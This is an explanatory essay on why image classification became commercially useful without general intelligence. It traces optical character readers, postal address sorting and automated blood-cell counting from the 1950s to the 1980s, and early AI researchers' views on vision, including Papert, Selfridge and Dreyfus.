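# How Image Classification Became Useful Without General Intelligence, and What That Implies for Judging AI Capability Claims

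## What image classification is, and what it would mean for it to need general intelligence

Image classification is the task of assigning an image one label, or a few, from a fixed list. Examples include identifying a scanned digit as one of the ten numerals, sorting holiday photographs into "beach", "dog" and "birthday cake", and marking an X-ray as normal or suspicious. Engineers have built many programs that do this usefully, and most of them can do nothing else. This is relevant to debates about artificial intelligence because a number of researchers once expected that recognising varied images would take something like a human mind. Whether they were wrong, and what a mistake here would tell us about other abilities, depends a good deal on what we mean by "image classification" and "general intelligence".

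### One photograph, several tasks

A photograph shows a brown dog on a city street, its lead trailing along the pavement. A woman is running some metres behind, a car is coming round the corner, and two bicycles lean against a wall.

Given a street photograph of a dog, a bicycle and a car, a classifier (a program that does image classification) has to return one word, such as "dog". The best-known version of the task comes from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and the yearly contest that researchers built on it. As Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the contest used 1,000 categories, and each photograph had exactly one correct label. A program returned several candidate labels, and the judges scored it on whichever came closest. It could therefore earn full marks on the street photograph without recognising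 the car, or lose them if the official label was "bicycle" and its guesses covered only the dog.

Locating objects requires a program to output more than a label. In the contest's single-object localisation task, a program had to give the label and draw a rectangle around one example of the object. In the detection task, it had to draw a rectangle around every example of every listed category, which for our street means five rectangles, for one dog, one woman, one car and two bicycles. The scoring penalised both missed objects and spurious ones. *OverFeat* (2013), a paper on a system for classification, localisation and detection, presents the three tasks in increasing order of difficulty, each one a part of the next. Segmentation is more detailed still, as the program labels every pixel as belonging to the dog, the car, the road and so on.

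Scene understanding means working out what is in an image, how the things in it relate and what is going on, well enough to answer open questions about it. Drawing a rectangle around every object doesn't tell you whether the dog has got loose, whether the woman is its owner or whether it is about to be hit. *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images* (2015) starts from the vision scientist David Marr's definition of seeing as knowing "what is where by looking", and adds the questions this leaves out: who is doing something, to whom, how, what caused it and what will happen next. *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding* (Williams, 2023) discusses a photograph of cattle beside a road. Besides listing the six cattle and five vehicles, a person can infer the direction of the sun from the shadows, predict how the picture would change if one cow walked off, and find it odd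 that no fence keeps the herd off the road.

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) drew the boundary in a practical way when they built *VQA*, a large set of open questions about images. They asked people to imagine a "smart robot" that could already name and locate every object and recognise the setting, the colours and people's expressions, and then to write a question that would stump it. People wrote about 760,000 questions, including whether a person in the picture was expecting company. A good detector could answer some of them by counting, such as how many bikes there were, but many call for knowledge that no label or bounding box contains.

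### Narrow systems and general intelligence

A narrow system is built or trained for one kind of task and cannot do others. "Narrow" describes only the range of tasks, so a narrow system may perform well or badly. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. It classes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and superhuman. A program that distinguished dog breeds better than any vet would belong in the same category.

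The definition is hard to apply in some cases. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) includes the objection that a language model does a great many things, and that calling it narrow because they all involve language makes the word meaningless. The paper proposes measuring narrowness instead by how much human work a system needs for each new use. The two definitions mostly agree for image classifiers. A program that reads digits cannot sort dogs until someone collects photographs of dogs and retrains it.

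General intelligence is the ability to handle most of the intellectual tasks that people can, including new ones. In machines it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers disagree about this definition. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten equally weighted abilities. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue in effect that people do not have general intelligence either. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is superb by human standards but plays much worse than an ordinary chess program. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California,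 they reason that no person is perfect or masters everything, so it is unfair to demand this of a machine, and that today's language models already show the breadth and depth we accept as general intelligence in each other.

The disagreement over definitions matters a lot for claims that general intelligence is "near", but less for classifiers. Neither a digit reader nor a program that can only pick among 1,000 labels qualifies as generally intelligent under any of these definitions.

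### What "AI-complete" commits someone to

People call a task AI-complete when they think only a machine with general intelligence could do it. Programmers modelled the term on "NP-complete", a label for a family of hard problems in the theory of computation. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives "The Vision Problem" as its first example of an AI-complete task, meaning building a system that can see as well as a human.

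AI-completeness only loosely resembles NP-completeness. Theorists can prove that a problem is NP-complete because they have an exact definition and a method for converting one problem into another. General intelligence has no agreed definition to use in such a proof, so calling a problem "AI-complete" is a conjecture that no narrower method will solve it.

*Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) explains how such a conjecture can fail, using the example of a photograph of a dog and a hat. One way to label the photograph is to give a machine knowledge about dogs and hats and have it reason from that knowledge, which is roughly what the founders of the field had in mind. The other is to fit a curve to data. A computer takes a very flexible mathematical function from pixels to labels and adjusts it until it gives the right labels for a large number of examples.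 Any behaviour corresponds to some function from inputs to outputs, so the success of this approach depends on whether the function is compact enough to compute quickly, and whether people can estimate it with the data and computing power they have. To call a task AI-complete is to bet that at least one of these conditions fails for that task.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a task needs general intelligence. Agrawal and colleagues report that captioning images had looked like a step towards "solving AI", until a coarse grasp of the scene plus statistics about which words follow which proved enough to produce reasonable captions. They proposed open questions about images as a harder test, but *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) acknowledges that those questions too might be answered without "true AI". The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016)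 calls the task AI-complete only "in its ultimate form", with no restriction on the questions or the answers. The Jargon File's claim is about seeing as well as a human, which covers all of scene understanding, so a machine that picks labels from a list, however accurately, does not refute it.

### Four things that fix a task

We can't call the task of "recognising dogs" easy or hard until we specify which inputs the machine receives, which answers it may give, how serious an error is, and what happens when it gives no answer.

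Rejection is when a classifier withholds a label for an uncertain input, which then goes to a person or another process. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as having two parts, a predictor that produces a label and a rejector that determines whether to output it. The paper distinguishes two reasons for rejection. The input may be ambiguous, as when a husky looks much like a wolf, or it may be unlike anything in the training examples, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is given a picture of a fox.

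Suppose, in an invented example, that a city uses a program to label street photographs "dog" or "no dog". Out of every 1,000 photographs, 900 are clear and the program labels 99% of them correctly. The other 100 are unclear and it labels 70% of them correctly. It therefore makes 9 errors on the clear photographs and 30 on the unclear ones, or 39 in all. Suppose also that a person can check a photograph for $1 and never makes a mistake.

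If the answers only feed an image search, an error might cost a cent. (Darwiche's example of a minor error is a search for cats that turns up a dog.) The 39 errors then cost 39 cents, and paying a person to check even one photograph would cost more. If each error costs $20, because a van goes out for nothing or a dog stays on the road, the 39 errors cost $780. Having a person check the murky photographs costs $100 and leaves 9 errors, which cost $180, for a total of $280. If each error costs $200, that same arrangement costs $1,900, but a person could check all 1,000 photographs for $1,000, so the program is no longer worth using even though its answers are the same.

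Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs *E* and a rejection costs *R*. If the program's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*, so the program should answer only when that is less than *R*, or when *p* is greater than 1 − *R*/*E*. If a rejection costs $1, the threshold is 95% when an error costs $20 and 99.5% when it costs $200. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) gives a medical example, in which a program names an illness only when it can do so with 80% confidence and otherwise recommends further tests. That threshold implies that a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error. The rule works only as well as the estimate of *p*, and a classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

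Three quarters of the errors come from a tenth of the photographs. Without a person to pass those photographs to, the engineers have to get the system to classify them correctly, which may be much more work than everything they have done so far.

Changing the inputs has a similar effect. With one fixed camera and good daylight, the murky photographs might disappear, and the program would make 10 errors per 1,000. If residents send in phone pictures taken at night and through windows, half might be murky, and the same program would make 155. The city could also change the allowed answers by asking for the breed, as a side task in the 2012 ImageNet contest did with 120 breeds. If it asked whether the dog is lost, the task would no longer be classification.

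Darwiche thinks that changes of this sort explain much of the commercial success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data). For example, early machine translation researchers judged a system by how far it fell short of 100% accuracy, while a person reading a foreign web page is happy with anything well above 0%. He calls the shift to a looser standard a positive development, provided that people notice it.

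### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments about AI capabilities often confuse three claims: that a task needs general intelligence, that general intelligence must be near because a machine has done the task, and that a machine that has passed a benchmark can take over the job. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, which researchers use to compare systems. The history of image classification bears on each claim differently.

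The claim that a task needs general intelligence is the easiest to refute, because a single narrow system that does the task disproves it. But it has to be the same task. A defender of the claim can fairly object if the system had easier inputs, fewer possible answers, less serious consequences for errors, or a person ready to step in. Much of the work in reading the history is checking for these four differences.

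The second claim, that general intelligence is near, usually depends on the first. If only a general mind could label photographs, a machine that labels them would be strong evidence that general intelligence was near. Without that premise, the main remaining support is that the methods behind the success may carry over to other tasks, which is sometimes true. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that researchers often treated better scores on ImageNet as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, recognising images is one of five skills under perception, which is one of four parts of visual processing, which is one of the ten abilities, so a perfect score there adds very little to the total. A single historical case cannot refute the second claim, since general intelligence might still follow soon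 after some success or other, but history can show how such inferences have turned out.

The claim about jobs has to cross two gaps, one of which is between the benchmark and the task in practice. A benchmark fixes all four parts of the task, often implicitly. The ImageNet classification contest took its photographs from Flickr and search engines, allowed 1,000 labels, counted harmless and dangerous confusions equally, and had no person to handle difficult cases. A hospital or a city would choose differently on every point. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends stating exactly what the score is supposed to show, listing the conditions under which it would show that, and then giving evidence that those conditions hold. Morris and colleagues add that a system may not perform at its benchmark level once deployed, even for mundane reasons such as an interface that most people cannot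 use well.

The other gap is between doing a task and doing a job. A dog warden recognises dogs, but also catches them, calms their owners and decides when to let a matter drop. Economists who estimate how much of an occupation AI could do usually begin by splitting it into a list of tasks, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) quotes the creators of one influential set of estimates conceding that their analysis would largely fail if that split misrepresents how people work. Even high scores are the wrong evidence for claims about jobs. The relevant evidence is the record of what happened in banks, post offices and clinics after the machines arrived, including who still had a job there and what they did all day.

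## Machines that read print and counted cells, 1950 to 1989

The first useful recognition machines went into offices that already paid people to copy print. In the early 1950s, computers and tabulating machines took much of their input from punched cards, so a company that wanted to process its orders or invoices by machine had to employ operators to read every document and key it in. In *Automatic Character Recognition*, a 1961 National Bureau of Standards survey, Mary Elizabeth Stevens put the error rate of card punching at up to one character in 500 when unchecked and up to one in 5,000 after verification.

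Stevens also calculated how a fairly poor reading machine could save money. Keying text with full verification cost between 1.5 and 5 cents a word. At 2.5 cents, 100,000 words cost $2,500. She assumed that a machine would cost a tenth of a cent a word, equipment included, or $100 for the same job. If it rejected 40% of the words and operators keyed those by hand for $1,000, the total was $1,100, less than half the cost of keying everything. Customers often demanded no more than one error in 100,000 characters from a machine, though they accepted one in 500 from typists. Engineers could often meet that demand by setting the machine to reject more.

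### Comparing a character with stored shapes

Template matching means recognising a shape by comparing it with stored examples and choosing the closest. Emanuel Goldberg patented an optical version in 1931. His machine projected the image of a printed character onto a photographic negative of a stored letter, which was clear on a black background. If the two shapes matched, the character's dark image covered the clear letter, the black background blocked the light around it, and no light reached a photocell behind the negative.

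Real print never fits exactly, so later machines measured how closely it fit. Suppose we divide the space for one character into 25 squares and store one pattern for P and one for R. The third pattern below is the character on the page, and "#" marks ink.

```
stored P       stored R       input
# # # # .      # # # # .      # # # # .
# . . . #      # . . . #      # . # . #
# # # # .      # # # # .      # # # . .
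# . . . .      # . . # .      # . . # .
# . . . .      # . . . #      . . . . #
```

The score for each stored letter is the number of squares on which it agrees with the input, ink with ink and blank with blank. The input is an R with a speck of dirt in the second row and missing ink in the third and fifth. Those three flaws fall on squares where P and R are identical, so each flaw lowers both scores by one point. The other 22 squares all agree with the R, but two of them, which form its leg, disagree with the P. R scores 22 and P scores 20, so the machine reports an R.

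The decision depends entirely on those two squares. If the ink had also failed on one of them, the scores would tie at 21. If it had failed on both, P would win 22 to 20 and the machine would make an error. If the machine required a lead of at least two points, it would reject the tie but still make the error.

Position matters more than dirt. A clean R shifted one column to the right, with its edge outside the grid, scores 11 against the stored R and 13 against the stored P. Much of the engineering in early readers therefore went into finding each character and lining it up.

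Jacob Rabinow, a US government engineer, built a reader on the best-match principle in 1954. It compared a typed character with each stored shape in turn, built up an electric charge proportional to the quality of each match, and picked the shape with the largest charge. It read one character a minute. M. L. Greenough and C. C. Gordon at the National Bureau of Standards then built an electronic version that took two seconds per character. It tried each stored letter at six horizontal positions and stopped at the first letter whose mismatch fell below a set limit. The order of the letters therefore mattered, and Q came before O because a printed Q might otherwise have passed for an O. The last stored shape was solid black, which any character would match, so reaching it counted as a rejection.

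Engineers soon stopped giving every square equal weight. Thomas Hartley, who worked at the electronics company Philco, described one way of doing this in *Postal OCR System* (2026), a recollection that the engineers' institute IEEE published after his death. His team's experimental machine of 1960 held the image as a grid of electrical signals. For each letter, he plugged resistors into the points that mattered, with values that set how much each point counted. The machine recognised the letter when the combined current passed a threshold. His first design recognised P. When visitors from the Post Office asked whether it could find an R instead, he rewired it and showed them that it could, without responding to the P in the same line. Burroughs, another manufacturer, built a typed-page reader for the US Army that checked 96 points, which its engineers had chosen by comparing the capital letters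 with one another.

### Rules about strokes

Templates suit one typeface at one size. The alternative was to look for features, meaning measurable properties of an image, such as an edge or a loop, that help decide its label. In 1951, David Shepard, a government cryptanalyst, built a reading machine called "Gismo" in his spare time (History of Information, *David Shepard Invents the First OCR System "GISMO"*). The next year he co-founded the Intelligent Machines Research Corporation to sell the idea. Clyde Heasly, who worked there, explained the method to a conference of linguists in *Character Sensing As An Input To Machine Translation* (1957).

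Heasly's example was a capital E moving past a scanner that swept up and down a fixed vertical line. Each sweep produced one long pulse while the upright was passing and three short pulses, one for each arm, while the arms were passing. Sweeps with no pulses then marked the end of the character. The engineers wired in a rule that identified an E by a long stroke on the left, repeated sweeps with three crossings in the middle and nothing on the right.

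This rule ignores the fact that the middle arm of an E is usually shorter than the others, a detail the engineers did not need, so it would accept an E from several typefaces that a template would reject. Somebody still had to decide how long a "long" stroke was and how much the spacing of the arms could vary. If the rule is too tight, the machine rejects worn type, and if it is too loose, the machine reads an F with a smudge along its foot as an E. Postal readers combined such rules with preparatory measurements. The engineering site Hackaday describes one that, by 1970, located the correct line of the address, measured the height of its first character to fit the scan to the line, and then identified letters by their strokes and curves.

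Context could also help machines read print. Stevens pointed out that no English word begins with "acoui", so a machine that had read those letters could replace the "o" with a "q". According to the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Rabinow later added dictionaries to his machines so that they could use context to identify smudged letters.

In all these designs, the knowledge came from engineers, who chose the shapes, strokes and tolerances. The machine could not read a new symbol until they had added it. They managed this for a few dozen printed characters, but handwriting varied much more. In 1961 the best accuracy Stevens could report on handwritten numerals was 80% or better. Machines could read them well enough for banks only decades later, using classifiers that learned from examples.

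### What was on sale, and what it could not read

Shepard's company installed a reader at *Reader's Digest*, in 1954 according to Vice's *How Computers Learned to Read* and in 1955 according to the National Bureau of Standards. The magazine's book club typed customers' names and addresses on cards, and by 1957, Heasly reported, the machine was reading them and punching 150 new cards a minute. It could not read some material that a person could. It was useful during sales promotions, when orders arrived faster than operators could key them.

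The manufacturer Farrington bought the company in 1959, according to the IT History Society's *Intelligent Machines Research Corporation (IMR)* (2015), and by 1961 it had more than 40 readers at work. A commercial reader then cost $120,000 to $200,000 or more and took up as much room as a small computer. The machines in regular use could read several hundred characters a second, but only from a limited set of characters, usually in one specified typeface. IBM had announced a reader for the type printed by its own accounting machines, with delivery planned for early 1962.

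No such machine could handle print that the buyer did not control. A page might mix typefaces, sizes and italics, or include footnotes and equations. Even ordinary typewriting was difficult, because two typewriters of the same make and model could leave visibly different impressions. The US Navy tried a Farrington reader on typed supply forms from the field. After staff removed the badly prepared forms, the machine read at least 80% of the rest. The error rate was 3.03% per document but only 0.33% per character, because each document contained many characters.

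Stevens judged that whether a reading machine would be practical depended first on the quality of the print, and then on the number and kind of characters. The cleverness of the recognition method was "of far less significance". In a 1959 survey that Stevens quoted, O. N. Minot predicted that machines would perform much more complicated visual tasks within two to five years. Two years later, Stevens found rather less progress than she would have expected given the large demand.

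The oldest goal in the field, a reading machine for blind people, was still out of reach. In 1912 E. E. Fournier d'Albe had demonstrated a device that turned print into sounds, but it did not recognise letters, so its user had to learn a code of tones. Blind readers want to read whatever has been printed, cannot ask publishers to change typefaces, and may have nobody nearby to handle the text a machine rejects. The commercial readers of 1961 were also much too big and expensive for a private home. Ray Kurzweil's company did not produce a machine that read ordinary pages aloud until the mid-1970s, when readers that could handle many typefaces were becoming common.

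### Changing the print to suit the machine

Most buyers of reading machines dealt with poor print by changing the print. Stevens found that most productive use of the machines up to then had been where someone controlled the input.

Petrol stations are the clearest example. Drivers paid on credit with an embossed plastic card, and the attendant pressed its number through carbon paper onto an invoice, often leaving a faint or smeared print. Shepard's company therefore designed the card's numerals with bold strokes, which would survive a light impression, and no small enclosed spaces that could fill with ink. Every digit differed from every other by at least two strokes, so losing one stroke could not turn it into another digit. Similarly, P and R in the grid above differed by two squares, and losing one produced a tie. The machine accepted a digit only if all its strokes and no others were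 present, so one damaged stroke led to a rejection rather than an error.

The card also carried a check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others. In a simplified version of the scheme, the check digit brings the sum of all the digits to a multiple of ten. The digits of 4725 add up to 18, so the check digit is 2. If the machine rejects the third digit, the remaining ones add up to 18, and the missing digit must be 2. If the machine instead misreads the third digit as a 3, the sum of 21 shows that there is an error but not where. Rejecting a doubtful digit was therefore better than guessing, and the typeface and the check digit both made the machine more likely to reject a number than to accept a wrong one.

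Where there was no check digit, offices relied on their existing procedures. One of Heasly's customers used a machine to read the amounts paid on accounts, and clerks compared the sum of each batch with a total calculated beforehand, as they had done to catch human operators' mistakes.

In 1956 the American Bankers Association recommended printing account numbers on cheques in magnetic ink, in a special typeface. Cheques pick up tellers' stamps, pen marks and grease, which affect magnetic readers much less than optical ones. By 1961 more than 12% of the banks served by one Federal Reserve Bank were using the system. Elsewhere, telephone operators wrote numerals around two printed dots, which made their handwriting regular enough for a machine to read. Form designers printed boxes to keep entries in place, and a German system described in *Optical character readers for document handling* (1965)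 used infra-red light to suppress background marks.

These measures became less drastic as the machines improved. Vice describes OCR-A, a 1966 typeface with angular letters that machines could read easily but many people found ugly. Two years later Adrian Frutiger produced OCR-B, which looks much closer to ordinary type because newer machines could detect finer detail.

### Reading the mail

The Post Office could not redesign its input so easily, since anyone could address an envelope. But it had a huge volume of mail to sort, and the alternative to machine reading was slow. The sorting machine it began testing in 1957 needed five people at keyboards to sort 15,000 letters an hour, according to Mailing Systems Technology's *Take Your Hands Off That Letter!*. A clerk who worked on later machines told USPS (2021), the Postal Service's staff news site, that the target was one letter a second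 and "there was a high error rate".

Philco won the contract for an address reader after Hartley's demonstration, and the Post Office installed one in Detroit in 1965. Time's *A Faster Sort of Mail* reported that it could process 36,000 letters an hour. The machine found the last line of the address, compared its characters with 6,000 stored combinations, and sent the letter to one of 279 bins. Each reader cost $260,000 and did the work of twelve clerks. The Postmaster General promised that no employee would lose a job because of it, since the volume of mail was growing by 2.3 billion pieces a year. About a fifth of mail had handwritten addresses, which the machine could not read.

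According to *More Effective Use of Manpower and Machines Recommended in Mechanized Post Offices* (1971), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the Post Office Department had 15 sorters with optical scanners by September 1970. Each sorted up to 42,500 letters an hour with two operators instead of twelve. The sender had to type the address in a set format and position, so in practice these sorters handled the mail of large businesses. The timing of the mail limited machine sorting more than speed did. Detroit, the most mechanised post office in the country, still sorted 4 million letters a day by hand and 2 million by machine. Its sorting machines stood idle nearly 70% of the time because businesses posted their mail at the end of the day and the department tried to sort it all within 90 minutes.

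Philco eventually delivered 30 readers. Hartley recalled that in one year they sorted over 4 billion pieces, more accurately than clerks at keyboards. At 42,500 letters an hour, every machine would have had to run about eight and a half hours a day all year. This is possible, but more than the Detroit sorters were managing in 1970. The Post Office handled 85 billion pieces of mail in fiscal 1970.

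Progress was slow after that. When the Postal Service asked for new readers in 1980, no American manufacturer had one that met its specification, and American firms built foreign designs under licence. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Review of Postal Automation Strategy* (1984) gives specified and tested figures for two makes. They accepted 53% to 80% of letters, depending on the kind of mail, and sent 1.1% to 2.4% to the wrong bin. The readers also printed a bar code on each envelope, which made later sorting easier because simpler machines could read it. Those machines accepted 96% of letters.

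The Postal Service also tried to change what senders wrote. It asked businesses to add four digits to the ZIP code, so that a machine reading only the last line of the address could sort a letter down to a city block. It offered discounts of up to 0.9 cents a letter, but by late May 1984 only 59 mailers had converted. The alternative was a machine that read up to four lines of the address and looked up the missing digits in a computerised directory, so senders did not have to supply them. The Office of Technology Assessment expected this machine to succeed with about 65% of letters that carried the five-digit code, and judged it the better investment.

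### Blood cells and cervical smears

Apart from reading print, the most developed case was the white cell differential, a blood test that reports what share of a patient's white cells belongs to each type. Traditionally, a technologist smeared and stained a blood sample and classified 100 cells under a microscope. *The automated white blood cell differential* (1994) describes this procedure as laborious and imprecise, and estimates that a technologist would have to count at least 1,000 cells to improve the precision significantly. The imprecision comes from sampling. If 5% of a patient's white cells are of one type, a perfect count of 100 cells can easily include anywhere from 1 to 10 of them, while a count of 1,000 will usually give a result between 3.6% and 6.4%. A fast machine could therefore be useful even if it classified each cell slightly less accurately than a person did.

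Engineers first tried to copy how technologists worked. From the 1960s, several companies built computerised microscopes that photographed cells and classified them from measured features. Some researchers changed the stain to make cells easier for the machine to classify. *Automatic leukocyte classification using cytochemically stained smears* (Tycko, Anbalagan and colleagues, 1976) describes one such stain, with three narrow bands of colour that were easy to separate, and a classifier developed on 223 cells of five types. *Visual and automated differential leukocyte counts* (Rosvoll, Mengason and colleagues, 1979) compared two image-based instruments, LARC and Hematrak, with people at microscopes and found good accuracy. The instruments also flagged abnormal results.

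Even so, the machines did not spread widely. *Performance evaluation of the digital morphology analyser Sysmex DI-60* attributes this to slow processing, limited automation and poor accuracy, while *Digital morphology analyzers in hematology* mentions only the first two. Given what Rosvoll and colleagues found, speed was probably the bigger obstacle, since an instrument no faster than a technologist lacks the main advantage of automation.

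In the 1980s, laboratories turned to counters that measured cells without taking pictures of them. In the Coulter type, cells pass one at a time through a tiny opening, and each one disturbs an electric current according to its size. *Evaluation of the Coulter Counter S-Plus VI* (Banfi, Pontillo and colleagues, 1988) compared such a machine with counting by eye on 2,271 routine samples and found discrepancies in 2.5%. This result was partly due to an easier task, since the machine sorted white cells into three groups rather than the five types distinguished under a microscope. *Comparison of two data interpretation programs in automated blood cell counters* (Tsuda, Setoguchi and Tatsumi, 1990) tested software that marked samples as normal, abnormal or suspect, with the suspect ones going to a technologist. The software missed fewer than 10% of the samples that it should have flagged.

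Simple visual machines also counted objects of particular sizes and shapes, and by 1959 they were commercially profitable. A factory counting or checking parts on a conveyor can choose the lighting and background so that each part appears as a dark silhouette whose area is easy to measure.

Screening cervical smears for cancer turned out to be much harder than counting blood cells. W. E. Tolles and R. C. Bostrom were already working on automatic screening when the National Bureau of Standards made its survey, but no machine took over the routine work before 1990. Both tasks involve classifying stained cells on a slide, but they differ in how much a few errors matter. In a blood count, one misclassified cell in a hundred moves the result by one percentage point, while in a smear, a few abnormal cells among many thousands can decide whether a woman needs treatment. Suppose a smear contains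 50,000 healthy cells and a machine classifies each one correctly 99.9% of the time. It will still report about 50 abnormal cells, and it will do so for almost every healthy woman. Raising the threshold for an alarm removes these false reports, but it also makes the machine miss smears with only a handful of cancerous cells. Overlapping cells and debris make individual cells harder to classify too. Passing suspect slides to a technologist saves little work if the machine passes on most of them, because she usually has to search each one from the beginning.

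## Why seeing was thought to need a general mind, 1958 to 1991

The engineers who sold reading machines chose tasks they could make easy. Researchers in artificial intelligence wanted something harder, a program that could look at an ordinary scene and name the things in it. The original documents make weaker claims than two common stories about these researchers. One story is that they thought vision would take a summer, and the other is that everyone thought it would take a machine with a human-like mind. Both stories have a real basis, but some of the people now cited for the second were claiming something else.

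### Two months for part of a visual system

In July 1966 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted a project he could divide among a group of summer workers. In *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), he asked them to build "a significant part of a visual system". The system would divide a picture from an electronic camera into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

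The July target was a scene of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders, with a plain background and a single colour or texture on each face. In August the team would move on to objects of the same shapes with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing and coloured bands. After that it would add objects like tools and cups.

Papert sketched how the program might describe a cylinder. A cylinder standing on a table shows two faces, and the top one has a smooth outline that curves outwards everywhere. The outline of the side has four parts: a straight line, an outward curve, another straight line and an inward curve, with the two lines parallel and the two curves parallel. The program would report a cylinder when it found neighbouring regions with these outlines. As with Heasly's rule for reading a capital E, a person noticed what was distinctive about the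 shape and wrote it down.

The plan promised only part of a visual system, so it was less naive than the legend suggests. But the August scenes were much harder than the July ones. In the July scenes each face had one colour, so a program could find the faces by finding patches of constant colour. On a cigarette packet every letter and every band is a separate patch, and the program has to work out that all these patches make up one face. People do this easily, partly because they know that packets have printing on them.

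Eighteen months later the group's robot was still stacking toy blocks. Papert (1968) now wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that a machine would need knowledge of light, shadow, perspective and physical stability to see the world. He thought supplying that knowledge might be more than one programmer could manage on one computer of the time.

### Selfridge and Neisser on perception and problem-solving

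Other researchers had already treated perception as a central difficulty. In 1958 Oliver Selfridge, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, presented Pandemonium, a design for a program that recognised patterns. Many small routines each looked for one feature, such as a horizontal bar. Other routines, one for each letter, added up the evidence for their letter, giving some features more weight than others, and the program chose the letter with the highest total. The program could adjust the weights as it ran, but the features came mostly from the programmer.

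Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser discussed this limitation in a 1960 article, *Pattern Recognition by Machine*, which Hubert Dreyfus quoted at length in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). They wrote that no program could yet generate its own features, so its programmer's ingenuity limited what it could do, and they could "barely guess" how anyone might overcome this. They thought that people solve problems and run their lives by relying on their ability to pick out from their senses the patterns that matter for what they are doing. Selfridge and Neisser suspected that until programs could do the same, achievements in mechanical problem-solving would remain "isolated technical triumphs".

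Selfridge and Neisser claimed that general intelligence needs perception. This does not imply that perception needs general intelligence, nor does the second claim imply the first. A narrow system that recognised patterns well would therefore have removed one of the obstacles they described without refuting their claim.

They may also have been too pessimistic about features. In the early 1960s, Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler wrote a program that generated, tested and adjusted its own features. Dreyfus accepted that this showed the problem could be partly solved, but noted that the program had recognised only five letters.

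### Dreyfus's four areas

In his paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, argued that work in AI repeatedly had quick success on simple cases, led to confident forecasts and then stalled. Reading machines were one of his examples. In 1957 a translation researcher named Reifler expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 another, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, reported estimates that a reliable and versatile print reader was five years away. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard expected only machines that could read uniform material such as ordinary typewriting.

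Dreyfus blamed the halts on three ways people process information that he thought digital computers could not match. One, fringe consciousness, lets a chess player notice an undefended rook without checking every piece, because cues from the whole board affect what stands out. Another, essence/accident discrimination, is the ability to see what matters, as when a reader ignores a break in a printed letter. The last, ambiguity tolerance, is the ability to leave a meaning as vague as the situation allows. "Stand near me" implies a very different distance when a parent says it to a child in a crowd than when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, and neither listener needs an exact figure.

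Dreyfus thought that recognising complicated patterns took all three. When we see a tilted letter, we recognise it and also see that it is tilted, so we cannot merely be straightening it and comparing it with a template. Some patients with brain injuries could identify a triangle only by counting its sides and reasoning that triangles have three, and they could not cope with everyday life. Dreyfus thought a computer was always in their position. The parts of a pattern may also depend on one another, so we might not recognise a person's eyes if we saw them through a slit, without the rest of the face.

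His hardest cases were categories whose members share no common trait. He took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that members of a family resemble one another in overlapping ways, some sharing a build and others a gait. Somebody can always invent a new relative who resembles the others without exactly matching any item on a programmer's list of traits. We recognise such cases by their likeness to a typical one, as when a viewer decides an unfamiliar painting is by Cézanne.

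From this he built a classification of intelligent activities. The part on pattern recognition follows, with his examples from other fields beside it.

| Area | Examples from other fields | Pattern recognition | Kind of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic (learned by repetition) | Word-by-word translation | Instinctive recognition of rigid patterns | Decision tree, list search |
| Simple formal (explicit rules, calculable) | Nim, draughts | Simple rigid patterns, such as a typed page | Algorithm, or a limit on the search |
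| Complex formal (explicit rules, too many possibilities) | Chess, Go | Complex patterns in noise | Search cut down by rules of thumb |
| Non-formal (dependent on context) | Riddles, translating a natural language | Varied and distorted patterns | None |

The classification fits the commercial evidence of the time very well. Reading typed pages was the only visual task of any difficulty that companies could sell a machine to do, and the machines failed when the print was varied or distorted.

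It is less clear that Dreyfus thought recognizing varied patterns needed general intelligence. He said it needed a different sort of computer, one that worked directly with patterns and vague similarities, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had suggested, and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. He accepted that a digital computer could simulate a brain in principle, though nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. But he thought the three human abilities were also the ones we use to understand language and solve open-ended problems, so a machine that had them could probably have done most of what people do. Of the writers in this period, he comes closest to the view that the common story attributes to everyone.

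One of Dreyfus's arguments rests on a mistake about how fast a program's work grows. He warned that recognising a pattern by many traits leads to "exponential growth", as in chess. This is true if the program works through a tree of questions, because a tree that covers every combination of 20 yes-or-no traits has 1,048,576 endings. Adding up weighted evidence for the same traits, as Pandemonium did, takes 20 multiplications for each letter, or 520 for the alphabet. Doubling the number of traits squares the size of the tree but only doubles the number of multiplications. Dreyfus mentioned both methods and applied the same objection to each.

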